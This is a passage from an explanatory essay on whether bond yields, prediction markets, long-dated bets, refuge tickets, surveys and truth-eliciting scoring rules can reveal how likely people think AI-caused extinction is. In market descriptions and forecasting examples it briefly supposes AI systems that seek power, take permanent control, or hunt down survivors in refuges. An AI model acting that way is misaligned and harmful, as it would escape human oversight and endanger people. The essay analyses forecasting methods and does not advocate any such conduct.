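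A large fall in saving does not necessarily support reading beliefs from bond yields. In the version of the theory where each point of extinction risk adds a full point to the interest rate, people's consumption does not change, so total saving does not fall. If nuclear fear reduced national saving as much as Slemrod estimated, interest rates must have absorbed only part of the effect. Comparing countries adds a complication. A country where people fear nuclear war can borrow from one where they are less afraid, so its saving falls while its interest rate barely moves, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

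Slemrod suggested that nuclear fear might also affect asset prices and the interest rates on bonds of different maturities, but the studies of saving do not test this. A rough comparison of American yields is inconclusive. In 1953, with the Doomsday Clock at two minutes to midnight, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded about 3 per cent and inflation was about 1 per cent. At the end of 1983, when more than half of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, the yield was nearly 12 per cent and inflation about 4 per cent. By the end of 1989, the yield was about 8 per cent and inflation between 4 and 5 per cent. The fall in yields during the 1980s fits the theory, but the high rates of 1983 also followed the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation. The low yields of 1953 do not fit the theory if investors thought the risk was as high as the clock implied.

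The missile crisis allows a closer test because the danger was brief. Buyers of six-month and ten-year bonds on 23 October faced the same few days of danger. Any chance of extinction in those days would have lowered both bonds' prices by the same percentage, but raised the six-month bond's yearly yield about twenty times as much as the ten-year bond's. The table shows the predicted yield changes in percentage points.

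| Chance of extinction during the crisis | Six-month yield | Ten-year yield | Ten-year yield minus six-month yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.2 | +0.01 | −0.2 |
| 1% | +2.0 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 10% | +21 | +1.05 | −20 |

Burdekin and Siklos found that the gap between the two yields was fairly stable during the crisis, apart from some sharp one-day rises, and fell afterward. Fear of extinction should have narrowed the gap during the crisis and let it widen afterward. Burdekin and Siklos interpret the wider gap as a sign of political uncertainty. Investors who feared a war short of extinction might also have bought short-term government debt because it was safe and easy to sell, which would have lowered the six-month yield and widened the gap.

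Investors could have seen some risk of extinction without yields showing it, because the Federal Reserve strongly influenced short-term rates and people who feared the worst may not have traded. But if the theory worked over such a short period, a 1 per cent chance of extinction should have added about 2 percentage points to the six-month yield. This is the most direct evidence in these cases on whether fear of annihilation raises interest rates, and it does not support the theory.

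## Bets and contracts designed to reveal the belief

People buy bonds, shares and gold for many reasons unrelated to extinction, and those reasons obscure any effect that fear of extinction has on prices. Several economists and forecasters have therefore tried to design bets that depend on the chance of extinction and little else. Some of these bets have been made, mostly for small sums.

### A contract that pays on extinction

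The most direct design is a pair of shares. For every $1 that traders deposit, an exchange issues one share that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by a certain date and another that pays $1 if it is not. Like any contract that pays only on extinction, the extinction share should cost nothing, regardless of what traders believe, so the survival share should cost the full dollar.

The price of the extinction share can nevertheless stay well above zero. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on deposits, while safe lending earns 4 per cent a year. A dollar in four years is worth 85.5 cents today (1 ÷ 1.04⁴), so nobody should pay more than that for a survival share, even if they are certain that humanity will survive. The extinction share can therefore trade at up to 14.5 cents without anyone having a reason to correct the price. An observer might infer that traders saw a 14.5 per cent chance of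 extinction within four years, even if none of them expected it at all.

| Years until the contract ends | Most that a survival share is worth | Highest extinction price that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 4 cents |
| 4 | 85.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| 14 | 58 cents | 42 cents |
| 74 | 5.5 cents | 94.5 cents |

Somebody still has to buy the extinction shares at these prices. The buyer might be joking, making a point, or hoping to sell at a profit after alarming news. To profit, she must find another buyer with the same hope, since the share is worthless at the end.

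Fear of extinction could raise the limit indirectly, by raising the safe interest rate. If that rate rose to 6 per cent, the four-year limit would rise from 14.5 to about 21 cents, but anyone could learn as much from the interest rate itself. If the exchange paid the safe rate on deposits, the limit would be zero.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the large exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi have no market on whether humanity will go extinct by a given date. The post suggests this is because everyone could make a guaranteed profit by buying survival shares, which pay $1 if humanity survives. But a four-year survival share that costs 90 cents earns only 2.7 per cent a year, so a trader who could get 4 per cent elsewhere would not buy it.

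Such questions are common on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana. The forum post *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that the prices behave like opinion polls, because people who bet on extinction cannot win and people who bet against it can earn more elsewhere. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". The prices measure what Manifold's users choose to say, weighted by how much mana they bet.

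One of these markets, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, could pay out only after everyone was dead. In May 2026 it had nine traders, and its prices were 55 per cent for Anthropic, 48 per cent for OpenAI and 35 per cent for Google. The prices of 13 possible answers added up to 365 per cent, although under the main rule the winning answer is the organization whose AI was most responsible. If traders could have collected their winnings, they would have had good reason to bet against most of the 13.

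Another market is settled by a later judgment instead of by the event itself. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is to be decided by a poll of experts in 2100 on what probability it was reasonable in 2023 to assign to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. It stood at 38 per cent in September 2025, with 17 traders. The experts would know that humanity had survived, and might decide either that the danger was small or that people were lucky. The price is therefore a forecast of what survivors will think, and traders must wait 74 years to collect.

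### Payment in advance

A person who expects the world to end can still benefit from a bet if she receives her winnings first. *Betting on bad futures*, another forum post, describes a version that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back more later if the world still exists.

Suppose the optimist pays the pessimist $100 now and is owed $200 in ten years. Suppose each of them, if certain of survival, would value $148 in ten years the same as $100 now, which corresponds to an interest rate of 4 per cent. The promise of $200 is then worth $100 today if the chance of survival is 148 ÷ 200, or 74 per cent. The bet suits a pessimist who puts the risk of extinction above 26 per cent and an optimist who puts it below. An outsider who sees them agree learns that 26 per cent lies between their two beliefs.

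But this bet is a loan at 7.2 per cent a year. A bank that lends $100 for ten years also gets nothing back if everyone dies, so the survival condition adds nothing to an ordinary loan. The break-even risk therefore depends on how patient the two people are and on whether the pessimist will repay.

| Interest rate that would satisfy them if survival were certain | Chance that the pessimist fails to repay, if humanity survives | Break-even risk of extinction |
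|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 39% |
| 4% | 0% | 26% |
| 6% | 0% | 10% |
| 4% | 15% | 13% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.5% |

In the last row, someone with almost no fear of extinction would accept the pessimist's side, because she is impatient and might not repay.

The bet reveals even less if both people can use ordinary financial markets. An optimist who wants to save can buy a government bond that turns $100 into $148, or make the bet and receive $200. Both pay only if humanity survives, so he should prefer the bet even if he thinks extinction is 90 per cent likely, provided he trusts the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 6 per cent should refuse to pay the bet's 7.2 per cent, however likely she thinks extinction is. If thousands of people competed to make such bets, the terms would settle near the interest rate on unsecured loans, and an observer would again have to infer beliefs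 from an interest rate.

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 and then announced the bet in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030.

Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI they control. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him. If the official price index becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another.

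With a real interest rate of 2 per cent and certain repayment, the break-even risk over the 13 years is about 35 per cent. Caplan regards the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. He thought higher rates unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's catastrophe. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to say in the announcement that Yudkowsky was also trying to exploit this record to keep the world from ending.

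*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that nobody else took up the offer until 2026, when Greg Colbourn accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 if the world had not ended. The shorter period raises the break-even risk to about 46 per cent and the interest rate to at least 19 per cent a year after inflation, which is probably more than a borrower with decent credit would have to pay elsewhere.

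Colbourn had another reason for accepting poor terms. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a separate bet of €10,000, he wrote that the wager was partly a signal of how serious he was, and he thought a smaller sum would have had less impact. His willingness to pay for the signal suggests that his belief is sincere, but it also means he could have accepted the terms of his bets while thinking extinction less likely than they imply. A person who would pay $100 for the publicity alone would break even on Caplan's terms if the risk were about 24 per cent. She would in effect receive $350, made up of $250 from Caplan and $100 worth of publicity. At a 2 per cent real interest rate, that grows to about $379 in four years, or 76 per cent of the $500 she promised to repay.

 

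### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson proposed an asset that would keep its value until shortly before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets* he imagined a shelter, perhaps in a mine, stocked with years of food and power. Forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs would live there, and the shelter would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a given period. People would buy tickets at auction years ahead and then trade them.

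The price of a refuge ticket would rise with the fear of disaster, but also with general wealth and for other reasons. Hanson therefore wanted to compare it with the price of a ticket to a matching resort that offers little protection. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he made the resort as plain as the refuge and proposed pricing refuge tickets in resort tickets. Greater wealth would raise both prices, so it would affect their ratio less than it would affect either price.

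Suppose a week at the resort costs $1,000, and a ticket holder would value a place in the refuge at $500,000 if a deadly disaster struck that week. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 per cent, the refuge ticket is worth $1,500, or 1.5 resort tickets. The ratio would be the same if the chance were 0.05 per cent and the place were worth $1 million. A change in the ratio over a few weeks is easier to interpret than its level, because the value people put on surviving probably changes slowly.

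Hanson acknowledged other difficulties. Ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time, so he suggested selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority, and adding up their prices. The staff might also turn people away, and he had no good way to correct for changes in the number of places. Ticket sales would not cover the cost of the refuges, so someone would have to subsidize them for the information and the better chance of human survival.

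For AI, the main problem is that a refuge protects people from only some catastrophes. It might save them from an engineered virus or a war that AI helped to start, but an AI system that intended to kill everyone could look for the refuges too. If buyers think a refuge would be useless against that system, the ratio stays the same whether they put the risk of such an attack at zero or at 50 per cent. With only thirty places for amateurs, the price would also mostly reflect the beliefs of a few rich or very frightened people, unless sceptics could easily sell tickets they did not own.

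*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that a sensible bettor on such a risk makes money only if the disaster happens. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years pass without a disaster, and all that time people who saw no danger will seem to have been right. The objection is slightly overstated, since a bettor can sell the bet at a profit whenever other people become more afraid. But traders would still seldom lose money for being too optimistic. The post recommends bets on near misses instead, such as nuclear accidents or a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, because people survive them and they happen repeatedly.

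### Contracts on earlier events

Contracts on AI incidents, laws and survivable disasters can pay their holders. To infer traders' beliefs about extinction from the prices of these contracts, an observer has to know how likely traders think extinction is both if the event happens and if it does not.

Suppose a contract's price implies a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI incident. The same price is consistent with different beliefs about extinction. If traders think extinction has a 10 per cent chance after such an incident and a 1 per cent chance without one, their overall estimate is 2.8 per cent. If they think the chances are 30 and 5 per cent, the overall estimate is 10 per cent.

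Sometimes it is unclear even whether a higher price implies more or less existential risk. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model for safety reasons before a set date, and a short pause by one company is enough. A higher price could mean that traders think AI has become more dangerous, but a pause might also make extinction less likely. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* pays if a model reaches a given score on a public chatbot leaderboard, so it measures expected capability but not whether people could control the model.

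Contracts on large disasters seem to address the risk more directly, but they could not pay out after extinction. In March 2025, seven people had traded on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, and the price was 5 per cent. Yudkowsky commented that AI would kill everyone in most cases where this happened. That would leave the market covering only the less likely case in which half a billion people died and Manifold could still settle bets.

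Suppose traders see a 10 per cent chance of a disaster with survivors, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 70 per cent chance of neither. The contract can be worth something only in the 80 per cent of cases where people survive, so its price, after correcting for interest, is 10 ÷ 80 of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Traders who saw no risk of extinction and a 12.5 per cent chance of the smaller disaster would set the same price.

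This makes it easy to combine forecasts wrongly. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave even odds that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. If Manifold's 5 per cent covers all extreme disasters, the chance of one that wipes out most of humanity is 2.5 per cent. But if it covers only disasters that most people survive, the deadlier ones are about equally likely and add about another 5 per cent.

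Prices set by so few traders may not agree with each other. In June 2025, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a Manifold market with eight traders, gave a 3 per cent chance that a rogue AI would cause a million deaths by 2030. The other market had given a higher chance to a disaster about 400 times as deadly. Part of the difference comes from the rules, because the rogue AI market excludes incidents whose risks the operators knew about and ignored.

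Scrooge McDuck suggested using smaller AI disasters to estimate the chance of larger ones, since plagues, wars and financial crises often follow a regular curve. But an AI takeover may not lie on the curve, which is also a weakness of Hanson's extension of Pindyck and Wang's formula.

A bet can also cover outcomes broad enough to include both good and bad futures. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. One way to qualify is for inflation-adjusted world output to reach at least four times a reference level in some year. Karnofsky suspects that AI will cause such a change but has not decided whether it will be good or bad, so his side of the bet reveals little about how likely he thinks extinction is.

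*Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Kendiukhov created similar Manifold markets on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50 or 90 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. These markets can pay out while people are still alive to collect. But their prices depend on both the chance of extinction and the chance that Yudkowsky will foresee it and say so, and he has already predicted that extinction could come without people agreeing that it is near.

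### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract returns everyone's money if a stated condition is not met, so its price should equal the probability of the outcome given the condition. Hanson would use refuge tickets this way. If a refuge ticket cost 1.2 resort tickets conditional on governments adopting a policy and 1.6 conditional on their not adopting it, the premium over a resort ticket would be 0.2 with the policy and 0.6 without it, and traders would appear to think the policy reduced the danger by two thirds.

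In May 2026, Manifold's market *Conditional on the following events* gave the chance, under several conditions, that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

| Condition | Price if it is met | Price if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
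| Someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power | 45% | 13% |

At these prices, the chance of disaster is more than three times as high if somebody shuts down a power-seeking AI as it is if nobody does. A better explanation than shutdowns causing disasters is that a shutdown would show that such systems exist, so the prices should not be read as advice against shutting one down. The same problem affects Hanson's policy tickets. If governments adopt a safety policy only when they are frightened, the danger may be greater when the policy is adopted, even if the policy helps.

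The prices are also barely consistent with one another. The overall chance of the disaster must lie between the two prices in each row. The prices in the second row imply that it is at most 13 per cent, and those in the third that it is at least 13 per cent. Apart from rounding, both can be right only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and nobody will ever shut down a power-seeking system. Only two people had traded in this market, and neither could expect to gain much by correcting the prices.

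### What American exchanges may list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the American exchanges that sell event contracts to the public. Trading on CFTC-registered exchanges exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026).

National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer* (2026) explains that the CFTC can ban a contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, unlawful activity or something similar, and if the CFTC also finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The list does not include extinction by name. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* (2026) reported that under the June proposal, contracts on terrorism, assassination or war were "highly likely" to fail the public interest test.

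Under the proposal's broad interpretation of these activities, terrorism includes cyberattacks that cause serious disruption, if they involve intimidation and have some connection to a political or social group or ideology. A neutrally worded contract also counts if terrorism, war or assassination could bring about its condition. For example, a contract on whether a president leaves office involves assassination unless its terms exclude that possibility.

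On this reading, a contract on whether AI will cause a million deaths would involve terrorism and war, because terrorists or armies could use AI to kill that many people. An exchange could exclude those cases and keep only accidents and losses of control. An observer could then learn more from the price about the fear of losing control of AI, but after a disaster someone would have to decide whether a person or the AI was responsible.

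The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule will limit contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that it takes effect 60 days after official publication, so no earlier than February 2027. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, said he would try to have Congress overturn it.

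Exchanges sometimes remove such contracts themselves. Polymarket took down a market on nuclear detonation after a few hours and nearly $1 million of trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

Contracts on AI laws and leaderboard scores are much less likely to face these objections, but they are less directly related to extinction. Contracts that depend on a few people's decisions also raise concerns about insider trading. In November 2026, Kalshi paused markets on what President Trump would say, at the CFTC's request. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports that a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 from bets on his speeches. An employee who knew that an AI company was about to pause training would have a similar advantage in the AIPAUSE market. Her trades would make the price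 more accurate about the pause, but they would not show how much she feared extinction.

The people who trade on these exchanges are also not the investors who set bond prices. Sport made up 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly trading and 37 per cent of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Kalshi limits each member's position in its contract on AI legislation to $25,000 per version of the question. A pension fund with billions of dollars in bonds has little reason to form an opinion for a bet that small.

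## Surveys, and scoring answers that can never be checked

A pollster can ask people how likely they think extinction is and give every answer equal weight, whether it comes from a fund manager or a bus driver. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and nobody will ever be able to check their answers. Some psychologists and economists have tried to solve this problem with scoring rules that reward answers without waiting for an outcome.

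### What the public told pollsters in 2026

Several polls asked Americans about AI and human survival in September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for slower development. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the total for these three groups at about two thirds, but it falls to 37 per cent without those who chose "moderate". One respondent might use "moderate" for a 1 per cent chance and another for 30 per cent.

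Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38 per cent of adults very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These answers don't show how likely people think the threat is, because a parent who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still be very concerned. In the same poll, 52 per cent of adults said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

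CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, also found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own. But "harm" in the survey could mean anything from fraud to a massacre.

Political identity seems to affect the answers. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups had watched the same AI systems improve, so the new gap probably reflects differences in whom they trust or what they read. In the Politico poll, however, the same share of Trump's voters and his opponent's, 17 per cent, thought destruction almost certain.

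None of these polls asked for a numerical probability, and no published survey seems to have asked professional investors for one. The few remarks that journalists collected from analysts and fund managers in September 2026 are therefore the most direct evidence of what investors think. Even a survey of fund managers would not identify the marginal investor's belief unless it also recorded how much money each manager controlled and whether they had traded on their answer.

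### AI researchers and forecasters

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

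The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them to one another and could revise them. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

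The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates of the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100: 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table compares their estimates for AI with those of the AI researchers and of 912 college graduates whom the institute surveyed separately. The last column shows how much real interest rates would rise if all investors held the median belief, the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, and each percentage point of yearly risk added one percentage point to rates.

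| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Rise in real interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% | Unclear without a date |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 4 basis points |
| College graduates, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 3 basis points |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | half a basis point |

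Bond yields also move for other reasons, so nobody could detect changes this small. Even if investors agreed completely with the tournament's AI experts and traded on that belief, it would not be apparent from real interest rates.

The experts in the tournament may not be typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about extinction. About half of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. People who feared AI more also tended to fear nuclear war and pandemics more, so some of the disagreement may come from general pessimism rather than knowledge about AI.

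### How wording changes the answer

The largest known effect of wording comes from the survey of college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

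The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could be responsible. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a way to separate them. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing very small percentages, and others would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts, most of whom already had a view, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a much weaker effect could reduce the experts' figures by a factor of thousands.

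Respondents, at least among the public, probably don't have a number in mind before they take the survey. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1 per cent on one form and 1 in 10 million on another, and mean the same thing by both.

Surveys also differ in whether they include disempowerment. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be very difficult and that AI systems would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. A forecaster who accepts this could put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and of AI taking permanent control at 20 per cent. She would appear much more worried in the AI Impacts survey, which counts disempowerment, than in the tournament, which does not. The distinction matters less for bond prices if a takeover would end all property rights.

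AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its question. When one version asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median answer rose to 10 per cent. This is illogical, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably makes the danger easier to imagine.

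Another version of the question limited the period to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5 per cent. The researchers may think that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. The difference matters for bonds because a 5 per cent risk spread over 100 years adds about 5 basis points to the annual real rate, while the same risk spread over ten years adds about 51.

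The researchers were more consistent in another respect. In a separate question, they divided 100 per cent among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share they gave to "extremely bad" was close to their answers on extinction. Their numbers are therefore unlikely to be pure guesswork, although people who answer both questions in one sitting may be trying to look consistent.

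People who have no idea how likely something is often answer 50 per cent, meaning "it could go either way". A few such answers change the mean considerably. If 80 people out of 100 put the risk at 2 per cent and the other 20 answer 50 per cent, the mean is 11.6 per cent but the median is still 2 per cent. This may explain some of the gap between the researchers' median of 5 per cent and their mean of 16.2 per cent. But some researchers do think extinction is as likely as not, and a survey that collects only a number cannot distinguish them from those who are unsure.

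### What a survey adds to a price, and what it lacks

A survey records each person's belief separately, whereas an interest rate reflects only a consumption-weighted average. Separate questions about growth and extinction would also distinguish investors who expect faster growth from those who fear extinction, even if both beliefs imply the same interest rate. Researchers can use the same questionnaire to ask how much people save, as Russett and Slemrod did in 1990 to study the fear of nuclear war.

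Large differences between polls and prices do not prove that either is wrong. Suppose the 17 per cent who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity put the chance at 90 per cent within thirty years. That is a risk of about 7.4 per cent a year. If these people account for 17 per cent of consumption and plan their spending accordingly, the real interest rate should be about 1.3 percentage points higher than otherwise. If they account for only 5 per cent, the effect is about 0.4 points, which could easily go unnoticed in the yields of September 2026.

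Many of them may also not have meant it. Someone who sells her bonds or takes out an expensive loan because she expects extinction will be poorer if she is wrong, but a respondent loses nothing by ticking "almost certain" on a website, so she may do it to express anger at AI companies. Insincerity can also lead people to understate the risk. For example, an AI researcher may do so because he dislikes the thought that his work is dangerous.

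A sincere answer may still contain little information. A respondent may repeat a figure she has read, which is a form of herding, or may know almost nothing about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety research, and that those who knew least about it were the least worried. Learning about safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it.

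Kauk's study gives an extreme example of agreement without independent judgment. He put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. People who had all read the same articles could show the same false consensus.

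### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. She then receives an information score for her own answer:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

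Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction this century. If 30 per cent of people say yes and the average prediction was 20 per cent, each person who said yes scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.41. The other 70 per cent said no, compared with an average prediction of 80 per cent, so each of them scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people give it. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, which gives people a reason to predict carefully.

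Honest answers score better because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 40 per cent or 10 per cent of the population would honestly say yes. Someone whose honest answer is yes should then think the higher figure four times as likely as the lower one, because she was four times as likely to hold that opinion if the higher figure is correct. She therefore predicts that 34 per cent will say yes, while someone whose honest answer is no predicts 22 per cent. The table shows the information scores if everyone else answers honestly.

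| Answer given | Score if 40% honestly say yes | Score if 10% honestly say yes | Average score expected by someone who believes yes | Average score expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both people expect to score higher by telling the truth. The person who believes the answer is yes thinks others underestimate how common her view is, so she expects it to be surprisingly common.

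The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population, which economists call a common prior, and that they differ only because of what they have since learned. It also assumes that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. The original version needs a very large number of respondents, although later versions work with small groups. Finally, each person must expect the others to answer honestly, because otherwise honesty may not be her best choice.

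The common prior is the least plausible assumption for AI risk. People disagree about the risk after hearing the same arguments, which suggests that they started with different priors. People on one side may also misjudge the other. If worried people greatly overestimate how many others share their worry, they could raise the average prediction in the first example from 20 to 35 per cent. The 30 per cent who honestly said yes would then score −0.15 instead of 0.41, which is less than they would have scored by lying and saying no.

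When its assumptions hold, the truth serum works well at encouraging sincere answers. It also discourages simple herding, since an answer earns no bonus for being popular if everyone knows it is. It does not correct for ignorance, because the score for a sincere answer does not depend on whether the answer is right.

In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed a partial solution to this problem: choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. "Harrisburg" is therefore more popular than the average prediction, even if most people get the answer wrong. In the first example, this rule would choose "yes, at least 10 per cent". But the rule works only when the people who are right also understand why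 the others are wrong, and on AI both sides think they understand the other's mistake.

Prelec's laboratory has applied the truth serum to chess, medical diagnoses, artistic judgments and political forecasts, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*. In most of these areas, researchers can eventually compare the answers with a fact or an expert's opinion, but they could not do this for extinction.

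### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler approach is to pay people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two teams and reward each person for how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself.

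That is only one possible result. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a careful model. In each case nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if the others know that at least one forecaster always does the work, and if they all believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number. *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly describes the accurate answer as the natural one to coordinate on if forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy.

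In their formal model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about a prize that shrinks with the square of her distance from the others' average. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her own belief and the answer she expects from them, so if she expects them to be wrong, she does best to report something other than what she believes. If she puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, expects the others to say 2 per cent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right, she should answer (20 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4, or 6.5 per cent. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone receives unbiased information, so that her own belief is also her best guess of what the others will say.

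Private information causes a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language that nobody on the other team knows has an incentive to ignore it, because it will not affect that team's answers. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. The organisers can keep the teams anonymous, or use more than two, to prevent friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers in advance.

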